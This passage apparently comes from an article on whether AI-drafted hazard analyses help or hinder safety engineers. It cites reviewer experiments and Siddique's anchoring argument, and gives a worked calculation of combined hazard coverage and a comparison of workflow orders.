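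Other experiments show that reviewers can miss serious errors. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checking emissions figures missed most of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond its abilities. The consultants used GPT-4, so a current model might well manage that task. Neither group consisted of safety engineers.

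Siddique theorizes that a draft narrows the search for hazards because engineers spend their time checking what is in it and doubt any ideas of their own that the model did not also suggest. He estimates that checking takes 60–70% of their effort, but he did not measure this.

A short calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose an engineer working alone finds a share $h$ of all hazards and the model finds a share $m$. After reading the draft, the engineer finds only a share $x$ of the hazards it lacks. If the engineer keeps every correct entry, the two together find $m+(1-m)x$, which is better than the engineer alone if

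$$x>\frac{h-m}{1-m}$$

With $h = 0.7$ and $m = 0.5$, the draft helps only if the engineer finds more than 40% of the hazards missing from it. If checking the draft takes 65% of the engineer's effort, and the share of missing hazards the engineer finds, $x$, falls in proportion to the effort left, then $x = 0.7 \times 0.35 = 0.245$. Together, the engineer and the model find 62% of the hazards, fewer than the 70% the engineer would find alone. With a model that finds 65%, they find 74%, so the draft helps. Results from weak models may therefore exaggerate the danger, unless companies respond to better drafts by giving reviewers less time.

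The order of work also matters. If the engineer and the first model in this example worked separately and then combined their lists, they would find 85% of the hazards, provided they did not tend to miss the same ones. Siddique also suggests that the engineer could finish an analysis before the model checks it for gaps, or use the model only for formatting and cross-references. He argues that companies should assess the whole way of working, because tool qualification does not cover how a draft affects its reader.

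Having the engineer work separately from the model, or before it, protects the engineer's thinking from the model's influence but saves little labour. In the SimLingo example, assuming ten minutes for each of the 45 combinations, an engineer would spend seven and a half hours on the analysis before seeing any of the model's output.
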